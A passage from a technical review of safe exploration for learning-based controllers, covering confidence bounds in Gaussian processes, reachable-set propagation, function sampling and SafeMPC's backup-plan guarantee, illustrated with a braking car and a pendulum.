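They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the band failed to contain the whole function in 27 percent of cases on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function:

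| How β was set | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From the theorem, with the true norm and δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| From the theorem, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |

The test is an unfavorable case for β = 2, because the theoretical β is always at least the norm, which was 10. On a smoother function, β = 2 might do no harm. But an engineer with an unknown machine cannot tell which case applies, and SafeOpt is meant for settings where β cannot be tuned through failures.

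The first fix is to compute β from the data the agent has, as the formula with γ does. In 2021 tests by Fiedler and colleagues, this gave values of β between 4.2 and 5.0 for 50 measurements, with δ ranging from 0.1 to 0.0001. The band contained all 50 test functions in every one of the 10,000 repetitions. This β can be computed only after the data are collected, but the controller does not need it before then.

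The computing time of exact Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and Koller and colleagues kept at most 150. To handle larger data sets, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the process with a finite set of waves and derives a bound that accounts for the approximation error.

### When nobody knows B

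A harder problem, shown in the third row of the table, is that even a correctly computed β is unsafe if B is too small. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit, except in trivial cases. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that as long as safety depends on B, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice.

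By contrast, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, regard some knowledge of regularity as a reasonable minimum. They suggest overestimating the norm when it is unknown, although this slows exploration. In the brake example, raising B from 1 to 10 raises β to 13.7. The limit on the error at 6 m/s becomes 10.9 m/s², so the agent could not rule out that the brakes speed the car up. It could not certify a test at 6 m/s and would have to increase its speed in much smaller steps. Fiedler and colleagues object that an algorithm may get stuck altogether, and that engineers cannot judge which values of B are generous. The second objection seems decisive to me, because engineers who cannot tell whether B exceeds the true norm cannot safely rely on overestimating it.

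Their own remedy drops B from the safety check. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) assumes a maximum slope L for the score and a maximum noise E. If a setting x has a measured score y, another setting x′ is safe when

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ the safety threshold.

This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so β can be tuned freely. System identification, the branch of control that builds models from data, has long applied the same reasoning to dynamics. If the brake error changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each m/s of speed and the noise never exceeds 0.3 m/s², one test at 5 m/s determines the error at 8 m/s to within 0.9 m/s².

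LoSBO's main attraction is that engineers can often get L from physics or a detailed simulation. They cannot safely estimate it by experiment, because the experiments would have to be safe before L was known. LoSBO explored well on synthetic functions, but Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always will.

Another remedy is to estimate the norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, compute their norms, and set B near the top of the range. With enough functions, B exceeds the true norm with probability at least 1 − γ′, and this guarantee holds with confidence 1 − κ. Setting both γ′ and κ to 0.01 requires about 660 functions. They prove that the resulting tuning algorithm is safe and use it on a real inverted pendulum.

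The proof assumes that the norms of the real function and the random functions are drawn independently from the same distribution. The algorithm's designers choose that distribution when they decide how to generate the random functions. If the real function is much rougher than the random ones, the estimate can be too low. The designers therefore have to guess which functions are typical instead of guessing B. That guess may be easier to make, but it is no easier to verify.

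### The wrong kernel

The theorem also takes the kernel as given, while practitioners usually fit its length-scale to the data. Fiedler and colleagues show that the effect of a wrong length-scale depends on whether it is too short or too long. One that is too short is mostly harmless, because the class of functions it allows includes the smoother ones, though B may need to be larger because the same function can have a larger norm in the bigger class. A shorter length-scale also slows learning. With a length-scale of 0.5 instead of 1, the brake test at 5 m/s leaves a standard deviation of 0.99 at 6 m/s.

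The bound can fail if the length-scale is too long. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them using a length-scale of 0.5. The bound failed more often than permitted for 6 of the functions at δ = 0.01 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. The average β at δ = 0.01 was also lower than with the correct kernel (4.16 against 4.45), although a higher β was needed.

These failures are easy to miss in testing. Among functions generated by a different standard method, none violated the bound more often than allowed.

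They also prove a version of the bound that holds even when the assumed kernel is wrong, provided it never differs from the true kernel by more than a known amount. This version held in every repetition, but the bands were about 95 wide on average. Assuming the usual kernel variance of 1, the functions could not have exceeded about 5 in absolute value, so a band that wide excludes almost nothing.

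### Ensembles of neural networks

A deep ensemble doesn't require a kernel. Engineers train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as σ. This method needs enough data and computing power to train the networks, but it doesn't need a norm bound. It handles large data sets and complicated dynamics far better than an exact Gaussian process.

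However, no theorem comparable to the one above links the spread of the networks' predictions to the true error. The networks share their data and usually their architecture, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. Five networks trained on slow driving might all predict full braking power at 30 m/s, with hardly any spread, even though their training data include no overheated brakes. Multiplying the spread by a factor tuned on held-out data helps only for inputs that resemble those data, and exploration deliberately takes the agent to inputs that don't.

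Prajapat and colleagues say their approach works with any probabilistic model that provides an equivalent error bound. An ensemble does not provide such a bound by itself, so robot results with ensembles are evidence about the systems tested, but the guarantee does not cover them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error limit from any model's past errors. It sorts K past errors by size and uses the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the half-width of the next prediction interval. With 99 errors and α = 0.02, that is the 98th smallest. The next error is no larger than this half-width with probability at least 98 percent if it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely.

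An exploring robot violates this condition, because it moves into new territory and keeps refitting its model. Adaptive conformal prediction responds by adjusting the target after each step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ),

where eₖ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. With α = 0.02 and a learning rate η of 0.01, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.0098 and widens the next interval. A success raises αₖ by 0.0002 and narrows it slightly. It takes 49 successes to offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at one in 50 even if the data drift, provided that the interval becomes unlimited whenever αₖ reaches zero. But this is only an average over time. Twenty misses in a thousand steps could all happen in the same fast corner.

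*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to robots with control-affine dynamics, where the next state from a given state depends linearly on the command, plus a constant. The learned model keeps this structure, which makes the safety check a convex problem that can be solved in about 0.4 milliseconds. The check uses a barrier function b, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside. At each step, b may shrink by at most a fixed fraction, and the conformal half-width is added as a margin.

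Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true value of the barrier condition for the next step differs from its predicted value by at most the half-width. It does not bound the error of the dynamics at every input, and it does not cover all steps of a run jointly, so misses can add up over a long run. A miss need not cause a violation, since the error may be in the harmless direction. Even the single-step guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes 1 − α coverage at each step, while the adaptive update ensures it only on average over time.

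In simulation, the method did much better than this guarantee. Zhou and colleagues gave a cart-pole and a quadrotor prior models with the wrong masses, and added unmodelled wind for the quadrotor. In 100 experiments with each system, the cart-pole stayed safe throughout training every time and the quadrotor 98 times. Without the conformal margin, the cart-pole stayed safe 19 times and the quadrotor never did. They have not yet tested the margin on a physical robot.

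## Predicting many steps ahead without losing the bound

The confidence bound from the previous section covers one step from a known state. A return plan usually takes several steps, and after the first one the agent no longer knows the state exactly. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and its brakes decelerate it at between 4 and 6 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, its speed is between 9.4 and 9.6 m/s. To predict the next tenth of a second, the planner needs a bound that covers every speed in that range, because the brakes may behave differently at each one. After a full second, the range has widened to between 4 and 6 m/s.

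The planner needs the reachable set for each step, which is the set of all states the system could be in at that step. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most learned models, so methods with a guarantee compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system can't be in one at that step. But the larger set can become so large that the planner rejects safe plans.

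The errors at successive steps are also correlated, because one unknown function causes them all. Suppose a car's steering is up to 10 percent stronger or weaker than its model predicts, and the car is commanded to turn 0.2 radians left and then 0.2 radians right. Both turns are off by the same proportion, so the errors cancel and the car returns to its original heading. A planner that allows a different error at each step must also consider steering that is strong to the left and weak to the right, so it predicts a heading error of up to 0.04 radians when the actual error is zero.

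Instead of applying a one-step model repeatedly, one can learn a separate model for each number of steps ahead. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes that these direct models give an exact Gaussian distribution at every step. But a model that predicts ten steps ahead takes all ten actions as inputs, so it needs much more data. The methods below use a one-step model repeatedly.

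### Carrying an ellipsoid forward

Koller and colleagues describe the possible states with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. The ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q is the set of states x for which

(x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1.

In one dimension, this is an interval of half-width √Q. Ellipsoids are convenient because a linear function turns one ellipsoid into another without any approximation. SafeMPC starts from the measured state, an ellipsoid of size zero, and computes each following ellipsoid in four steps:

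1. Linearize the prior model h around the centre p and the planned action u. If A is the matrix of slopes of h with respect to the state, the linear model changes the shape from Q to AQAᵀ. The new centre is h(p, u) + μ(p, u), where μ is the learned correction.
2. Bound everything this leaves out. For state component j, the remaining error is at most dⱼ = βσⱼ(p, u) + ½Lₕl² + L_g l, where l is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid.
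3. These limits form a box. Enclose it in an ellipsoid with shape Q_d = n · diag(d₁², …, dₙ²), where n is the number of state components.
4. Add the two ellipsoids. Their sum is generally not an ellipsoid, so enclose it in one.

The result is the update

p₊ = h(p, u) + μ(p, u),

Q₊ = (1 + 1/c) AQAᵀ + (1 + c) Q_d.

Any positive c gives a valid enclosure. Koller and colleagues choose c = √(tr(AQAᵀ) / tr(Q_d)), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, because it makes the trace of Q₊ as small as possible. On the first step Q is zero, and Q₊ is simply Q_d. (For step 3 they print √n · diag(d₁, …, dₙ), apparently a slip, since the entries of Q are squared lengths.)

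In the formula for dⱼ, βσⱼ is the confidence bound at the centre. The term with l² covers the curvature of the prior model, and Lₕ limits how fast the slope of component j can change. The term L_g l accounts for how the true error g may vary across the ellipsoid, since step 1 uses the learned correction only at the centre. L_g is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the slope of g. With the squared-exponential kernel and a variance of 1, the slope of g is at most B/ℓ, so underestimating B also makes this term too small.

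Each enclosure adds states that the machine cannot reach. Lₕ and L_g are worst cases over the whole operating region, even if the dynamics are almost linear along the planned trajectory. The distance l depends on the longest axis of the ellipsoid, so a large uncertainty in position increases the error allowed for speed, even when position has no effect on speed. The ellipsoid that replaces the box is √n times as wide along each axis, or twice as wide for a system with four state components. The final enclosure adds slack unless the two ellipsoids have the same proportions. The next step treats all of this slack as real uncertainty.

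In exchange, the guarantee does not weaken as the plan gets longer. The one-step bound holds for all inputs at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true state at every step is inside that step's ellipsoid. The proof requires every ellipsoid to stay inside the region where the one-step bound applies.

In their 2019 paper, Koller and colleagues add a variant that linearizes the learned correction as well as the prior model. The remainder then depends on how fast σ and the slopes of h and μ can change. Engineers know these functions and can compute all three rates, so the variant does not need L_g. It may also give smaller ellipsoids.

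### Feedback and tubes

A system with one state variable shows how quickly the sets can grow. Let

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + eₜ, with |eₜ| ≤ 0.05.

Without control, the state drifts away from zero, as an upright pendulum does. If the planner fixes all its commands in advance, the half-width of the reachable set follows rₜ₊₁ = 1.2rₜ + 0.05. The half-width reaches 1.3 after ten steps and 9.3 after twenty.

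These numbers are too pessimistic, because the controller will measure the state at every step and can correct its course. A plan can include those corrections by specifying a control rule in place of a fixed command:

uₜ = vₜ − 0.7(xₜ − pₜ).

Here pₜ is the planned state and vₜ is the planned command. Each step now multiplies any deviation from the plan by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and then the new error adds at most 0.05. The half-width approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.10 and never exceeds it.

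| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width without feedback | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Half-width with feedback | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.097 |

Control engineers call the sequence of sets around a planned path a tube. The planner moves the centre line and keeps the whole tube clear of the constraints. If x must stay below 1, the planned state at step five may be as high as 0.90 with feedback but only 0.63 without it. For an ellipsoid and a constraint aᵀx ≤ b, the test is

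aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b,

which a computer can evaluate directly.

Feedback corrections use up part of the available command. In the example they can be as large as 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the planned commands have to stay that far from the motor's limits. Feedback also makes the action depend on the uncertain state, which increases the distance over which g can vary. Suppose the limit of 0.05 applies only at the centre of the set and g has a slope of up to 0.1 with respect to both state and action. The factor with feedback is then about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and the half-width settles at 0.13. This is still far better than without feedback, where the factor is 1.3 and the half-width reaches 0.45 by step five.

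In the general update, feedback with gain matrix K replaces A with A + BₕK, where Bₕ contains the slopes of h with respect to the action. Koller and colleagues choose K before planning because optimizing it along with the commands seemed too hard numerically and seemed to require too much computation.

Even with feedback, the ellipsoids limited how far ahead SafeMPC could usefully plan. On the simulated pendulum, it explored best with a horizon of four steps. With a horizon of one, the agent could move only one step outside the safe region. With five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the agent explored too cautiously, at least until it had more data. Using the theoretical β instead of 2 would have made the ellipsoids even wider.

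More recent work builds tubes for neural network models. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) truncates the Gaussian noise that a network predicts to an ellipsoid, then propagates the ellipsoid along a planned path using a linear approximation and an allowance for the linearization error. The paper proves that, under its stated assumptions, the tube contains the reachable states.

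*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) computes enclosing sets for systems whose dynamics model and controller may both contain neural networks. The sets are differentiable, so a planner can calculate how a small change in its actions would change them. According to the paper, the central challenge is still to compute tight, valid sets fast enough for a planner to use them repeatedly while the robot runs. The bounds also assume a known limit on the uncertainty, which for a learned model must be obtained separately.

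### Gaussian approximations

Many planners carry a probability distribution forward instead of a set. They describe the current state as a Gaussian, then calculate the distribution of the next state. A nonlinear model generally turns a Gaussian into some other distribution, and the exact calculation is intractable. Moment matching replaces the new distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance before predicting the following step, ignoring skewness and everything else about its shape.

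Koller and colleagues used two rougher versions. In 2019 they approximated the mean and covariance with a Taylor expansion. In 2018 they evaluated the model only at the mean of the current state and took the variance there as the entire variance of the next state. This drops the uncertainty from earlier steps, so in the one-variable example the half-width would be 0.05 at every step. They used these approximations only to plan for information or reward, and relied on the ellipsoids for safety.

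Gaussian methods take little compute, and they give narrower bands because they account for errors partly cancelling. Suppose the error in the example without feedback has a standard deviation of 0.025, so that two standard deviations equal the earlier limit of 0.05. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and two standard deviations after five steps are 0.17 instead of 0.37.

But if the error is one unknown constant, the errors at different steps don't cancel. Two standard deviations then come to 0.37, and the band of 0.17 contains the state only 64 percent of the time instead of 95. Ignoring the correlation makes the Gaussian band too small here, which is dangerous, whereas in the steering example it made the worst-case set too large.

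*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) identifies the mistake as treating all uncertainty about the model as process noise, when it should be treated like a constant unknown parameter. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show that earlier work on uncertainty propagation wrongly assumed that successive states are independent, and propose a piecewise linear approximation of the Gaussian process to reduce the problem. According to the 2025 survey, neglecting correlations between states can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate, depending on the kind of uncertainty.

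Correcting the correlation would still not prove safety, because the true distribution may have heavier tails than the Gaussian that replaces it, and these methods do not bound the difference. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that planners based on such approximations often work well in practice, but object that the constraints leave out the approximation error and typically cover only a finite horizon.

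Researchers nevertheless use moment matching in safety checks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies it to a linear backup controller and obtains a sequence of ellipsoids, each with a given probability of containing the state. Because the calculation drops the higher moments, that probability is approximate. The paper notes that random simulation, an obvious alternative, is inefficient for rare events. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 independent simulated runs with no failures.

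### Sampling whole functions

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) keeps the correlation by sampling entire dynamics functions. Each sample is a complete guess at the unknown error g, and the planner simulates the same plan under each guess to get one trajectory per sample. A sampled function stays the same along its trajectory, so if the model links the strength of left and right steering, a sample with strong steering to the left also has strong steering to the right.

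A computer cannot store a random function's value at every input, but it needs only the values along the trajectory. It draws a value at the first state, adds that value to the Gaussian process as a noise-free measurement, computes the next state and draws again there. If the trajectory returns to an earlier input, the draw gives the same value as before.

Ordinary sampling gives a set that is too small, because the true trajectory may lie outside all the simulated ones. Prajapat and colleagues fix this in two stages. They first draw enough functions that, with high probability, at least one is within ε of the truth at every input. Nobody knows which one it is, so the plan has to be safe for all of them. They then put a ball around every simulated state to cover the remaining error. If the unknown part adds directly to the state, the radius after k steps is

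(ε + w̄)(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹),

where w̄ is the largest possible disturbance and L limits how fast the true dynamics can separate two nearby states. The union of the balls at each step contains the true state with probability at least 1 − δ, jointly for all steps.

When L is greater than 1, the balls still grow exponentially, but they start much smaller. In the one-variable example without feedback, with ε = 0.005 and no noise, the radius after five steps is 0.037, a tenth of the earlier half-width. The spread of the sampled trajectories represents the rest of the uncertainty.

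New data can rule out some of the samples. After each real step, the controller recalculates every sample's trajectory from the measured state and compares it with the previous prediction. It discards a sample if the two differ by more than a limit that a function within ε of the truth could never exceed. So if the original set contains a sample within ε of the truth, the controller never discards it.

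Vignola and colleagues instead clip sampled functions, which they draw before any data arrive and keep throughout learning. Whenever the confidence band narrows, they move any value outside the band to its nearest edge. If the band contains the true function, clipping never moves a sample further from it. To allow for the remaining error, they lower the permitted cost by an amount proportional to the tolerance and to the square of the episode length. Their method bounds expected cost, so it uses the samples to check averages over noisy runs and does not enclose every possible state.

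### How many samples are enough?

The number of samples depends on how likely a random function is to be close to the true one. For a single state component, let exp(−φ) be the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within the tolerance of zero everywhere. A smaller tolerance means a larger φ. The true error is generally not zero, but its norm is at most B, and this lowers the probability by at most a factor of exp(−B²/2). If there are d state components, all of them must be close at once, so the probabilities multiply. Each sample then succeeds with probability at least

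q = exp(−d(B²/2 + φ)).

The chance that all M samples fail is at most (1 − q)ᴹ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the bound that Vignola and colleagues use:

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

They adapted it from a theorem by Prajapat and colleagues, who sample after conditioning on data and replace B²/2 with a constant calculated from that data. As with the one-step bound, the true function only has to satisfy the norm bound and doesn't have to be a typical draw from the Gaussian process.

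With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, the required number of samples is:

| State components d | Samples required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 444 |
| 2 | about 66,000 |
| 3 | about 9.8 million |
| 4 | about 1.5 billion |

Every additional component multiplies the required number of samples by about 148. Increasing confidence has a much smaller effect. With one component, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the requirement from 444 to 1,125 samples. Overestimating B greatly increases the requirement because B appears squared in the exponent. An engineer who assumes B = 10 to be safe needs about 3 × 10²³ samples for a single component.

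A tighter tolerance also requires more samples, and how many more depends on the kernel. Prajapat and colleagues show that for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel, the bound on the number of samples grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows more slowly but still faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

### Samples used in the experiments

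Prajapat and colleagues tested their reachable sets on a simulated car making an evasive lane change over 51 steps of 60 milliseconds each. The unknown part of the dynamics had three components. They used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples, and calculated the tolerance ε for each sample size at δ = 0.01. The set became tighter with more samples, and with enough samples it fitted inside the track, but beyond a certain point extra samples reduced ε only slightly.

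For comparison, Prajapat and colleagues ran Koller and colleagues' 2018 method on the same manoeuvre. Its ellipsoids grew exponentially, were already extremely conservative at a horizon of 14 steps, and became too large to compute at longer horizons. Part of the difference comes from how the two methods handle correlation, since a lane change is a turn one way followed by a turn back. Prajapat and colleagues also used feedback and a weighted measure of distance to reduce L to 1.0016. Over 51 steps, this multiplies the one-step error by about 53, whereas L = 1.2 would multiply it by about 55,000.

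Their second test stabilized a simulated pendulum with one unknown component. For ε = 0.002 and a 99.9 percent guarantee, 70 samples were enough, which implies that each random function had roughly a 9 percent chance of being close to the truth. The pendulum satisfied all its constraints. But each planning update took about 105 milliseconds, with a graphics card doing the sampling, and the pendulum needed a new command every 15 milliseconds. The method would have to be about seven times faster to control the pendulum in real time.

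In these tests, the guarantee's stated confidence is only as reliable as the estimate of the probability behind φ, which Prajapat and colleagues made by counting how many random functions fell close to the mean. Both models started with measurements on a regular grid over the relevant range of inputs, 45 for the car and 36 for the pendulum. The tests therefore show how well the method predicts with data from across that range, which is easier than exploring from a small safe region.

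Vignola and colleagues used far fewer samples than their theorem would typically require. Their Gaussian process experiments used 30, to match the computation required by an earlier method. At δ = 0.05, 30 samples satisfy the bound only if d(B²/2 + φ) is at most 2.35. In the example with B = 2 and φ = 3, that quantity is 5 for a single component, and the theorem guarantees only an 18 percent chance that at least one of 30 samples is close.

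The main runs also drew each transition independently. This brings back the false independence assumption, so the theory does not cover them. In a separate comparison on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, no violations were observed with either this shortcut or the whole-function method with clipping. Drawing new functions from the updated model at every episode led to small violations on the cart-pole. The differences are too small, and five random seeds too few, to show which method is safest.

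For the race car, Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks, which they describe as an empirical heuristic that the theorems do not cover. The sample-size bound is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not imply that 5 or 30 samples are unsafe. A plan can be safe even if no sample matches the true dynamics everywhere, for instance if several samples are more dangerous than the real machine along the planned path. The experiments suggest that this happens often enough to be useful, but they do not show how likely it is on the next machine.

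## Guaranteeing a way back at every step

A car is 30 m from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s. The agent must check whether it can safely accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. Its data show only that full braking slows the car by between 4 and 6 m/s². After accelerating, the car would be moving at 12 m/s with 19 m left. It would then need 12 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² and 18 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². Both distances are less than 19 m, so the agent may accelerate.

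Accelerating at 3 m/s² would leave the car 18.5 m to stop from 13 m/s. It would need 14.1 m with the strongest brakes but 21.1 m with the weakest, so the agent must not accelerate. Accelerating might well be safe, since any deceleration above 4.6 m/s² would be enough, but the agent cannot confirm this yet. If a few gentle braking tests then show that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the longest possible stopping distance falls to 16.9 m, and the agent may accelerate.

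Neither action would hit the wall within the second, but only one has a return plan under every model consistent with the data. SafeMPC checks for such a plan before it lets the agent act.

### The planning problem

At every step, the controller of Koller and colleagues looks for a sequence of N control rules π₀, π₁, …, π_{N−1}. It computes the reachable sets R₀, R₁, …, R_N that follow from them, using the ellipsoids of the previous section, and minimises a cost J subject to these conditions:

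- R₀ contains only the current state.
- Rₜ₊₁ contains every state the system could reach from Rₜ under πₜ.
- Every state in R₁, …, R_{N−1} satisfies the constraints.
- Every action that πₜ could command from a state in Rₜ is within the machine's limits.
- R_N lies entirely inside the safe region.

The last condition, the terminal constraint, requires the plan to end in the safe region. For the car, that region is again a standstill short of the wall. With one-second steps, the plan that begins by accelerating at 2 m/s² needs a horizon of four steps, one of acceleration and three of full braking, because the weakest brakes take three seconds to stop the car from 12 m/s.

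The safety proof does not depend on the objective J, so engineers can choose J to favour speed, low energy use or informative measurements. A bad choice can make the agent useless for its task, but it does not make the agent unsafe.

### When the planner finds no solution

The controller applies only the first rule of each plan and then plans again, as in any MPC scheme. SafeMPC differs in keeping the rest of the plan in reserve:

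1. Start in the safe region, with a stored plan that consists of the backup controller repeated N times.
2. At each step, measure the state and try to solve the planning problem.
3. If there is a solution, store it in place of the old plan.
4. If there is none, drop the rule just used from the stored plan and add the backup controller at the end.
5. Apply the first rule of the stored plan, observe the next state and update the model.

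Suppose the car has accelerated to 12 m/s and has 19 m left when the planner fails. The agent follows the stored plan and brakes. It tries to plan again after each second, and if every attempt fails, the car stops at least 1 m from the wall and the backup controller keeps the brake on.

SafeMPC's planner can fail to find a new plan even when the agent already has a valid one. A control scheme is recursively feasible if a solution at one step ensures a solution at the next, and Koller and colleagues explain why they cannot show this for SafeMPC. When the horizon moves forward by a step, the plan needs one more rule at its end, and the ellipsoid for that extra step must also fit inside the safe region, which is not guaranteed. The problem is also non-convex, so a numerical solver can miss a solution that exists. In both cases, the stored plan keeps the agent safe.

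The proof is by induction and assumes that the confidence bound holds throughout the operation, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The claim is that at every step the agent has a plan that breaks no constraint and ends in the safe region, where the backup controller takes over.

- **At the start** the system is in the safe region. If the planner fails, the backup controller keeps the system safe. If it succeeds, the reachable sets contain the true states, all of them satisfy the constraints, and the last set is inside the safe region.
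- **At each later step** the agent has just applied the first rule of a plan for which the claim holds. If the planner succeeds, the new plan satisfies the claim for the same reason as before. If it fails, the remaining rules still lead to the safe region, where the backup controller takes over.

The claim therefore holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole operation.

In 2018, Koller and colleagues required the backup controller to keep the system inside the safe region. Their 2019 version requires only that the backup controller never break a constraint once the system has entered the region. For instance, a controller that steers a car back to the middle of its lane may overshoot the middle, as long as the car stays in the lane.

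### Why an old plan survives new data

The agent updates its model after every step, so it may follow a plan that it verified with an earlier model. That plan is still safe, because new data don't change how the car brakes. When the agent made the plan, its reachable sets covered every braking strength the data then permitted. If the true strength was one of these, the car's path stays inside those sets.

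The old plan may nevertheless fail the safety check under the new model. Suppose a noisy measurement shifts the estimated braking deceleration from between 4 and 6 m/s² to between 3.7 and 5.2 m/s². By the new estimate alone, stopping from 12 m/s could take 19.5 m, and only 19 m are left. But the confidence bound holds for all updates jointly, so the true deceleration lies in both intervals. It is therefore at least 4 m/s², and stopping still takes at most 18 m, as originally calculated.

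Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) argue in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* that the main obstacle to updating a Gaussian process during operation is that successive error bounds are not nested, and a plan built around the old mean prediction may be infeasible around the newest one. Their controller keeps a collection of models and intersects their bounds, so an update can never enlarge the tube around a plan. It also optimises a weighted combination of the models' means and uses it as the central prediction. They prove that, with these changes, the planning problem remains solvable after each update.

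The method depends on a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which a feedback controller always brings neighbouring trajectories closer together. Engineers have to compute the metric before operation, and for some systems the calculation has no solution. Dubied and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated quadrotor flying close to the ground, where the airflow is hard to model.

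Prajapat and colleagues' sampling method avoids the problem more simply. Their planner searches for one sequence of commands that works for all the sampled dynamics functions, and every simulated trajectory must end in a slightly shrunken safe region. New data can only remove samples, so an update never adds constraints.

A more restrictive approach rejects some model updates. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, add a measurement to the model only if doing so does not raise the cost of the best plan from the same state. They use this rule because they want the controller to settle at a target, and noise or an outlier can make the model worse. In their simulations of a chemical reactor, the rule also discarded measurements with valuable information. SafeMPC can accept every measurement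 because its stored plan remains valid whatever the new model predicts.

### How far ahead should the agent plan?

In 2018, Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The agent started with 25 measurements from inside the safe region, and its only task was to learn the dynamics. In the first experiment, it could place the pendulum in any state before each action. Among the states and actions from which it could verify a return plan, it chose the pair its model was most uncertain about. Koller and colleagues repeated the experiment for horizons of one to five steps and measured how much information the data contained about the unknown part of the dynamics.

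A horizon of four gave the best result. The agent learned quickly at first with a horizon of one, which kept it within a step of the safe region, but the information it gathered soon levelled off. With a horizon of five, it learned slowly at first.

The one-variable example from that section shows why long plans are hard to verify at first. Without feedback, the half-width of the reachable set was 0.27 after four steps and 0.37 after five. If the safe region extends from −0.3 to 0.3, a four-step plan fits only if its centre ends within 0.03 of zero, and a five-step plan cannot fit at all. If more data halve the one-step error, the half-width after five steps falls to 0.19 and a five-step plan can fit. In the pendulum experiment, the longer horizons also overtook the shorter ones once the agent had gathered some data.

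A longer horizon would do no harm if the planner could stop as soon as the reachable set was inside the safe region. SafeMPC fixes the horizon N in advance and checks the terminal constraint only at the last step, so a plan that returns to the safe region early may still fail the constraint. Koller and colleagues suggest letting the horizon vary, or lengthening it when the agent stops learning much at the current one.

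They then let the agent explore for 200 steps without resets. A horizon of four was again best, with five slightly behind. In Koller and colleagues' 2019 results, horizons of three and four were about equal after 50 steps, and four was clearly ahead after 200.

The best number of steps will differ for other machines because it depends on the size of the safe region, the length of a control step and the width of the confidence bound. The pendulum task was also easier than Koller and colleagues describe. They write that the motor's limits make the pendulum fall beyond a certain angle, but by their published constants gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 N m and the motor can deliver 1 N m.

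A more recent test used a β from the theory. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* repeats the pendulum exploration with a four-step horizon and a 95 percent confidence level for each of the two state components, which together guarantee at least 90 percent. The paper reports that the trajectories stayed within the limits with both an exact Gaussian process and its faster approximation. SafeMPC can therefore explore without the shortcut of β = 2, at least under favourable conditions. The measurements had very little noise, the assumed mass was within 1 percent of the true one, and the norm bound came from noise-free samples of the true model error, which an agent on a real machine would not have.

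### Exact knowledge of the state

SafeMPC's planner starts from a single point, so its proof requires the controller to know the current state exactly, which real sensors never allow. Koller and colleagues note that the guarantee can be extended to inexact measurements by starting from a set that contains every state consistent with the measurement.

This can change which actions the agent may take. Suppose the car measures its distance to within 0.5 m and its speed to within 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, it is 29.5 m from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s. After accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second, it would have 18.3 m left but might need 18.6 m to stop. The agent therefore can't accelerate at 2 m/s², as it could with perfect sensors, but it may still accelerate at 1.8 m/s².

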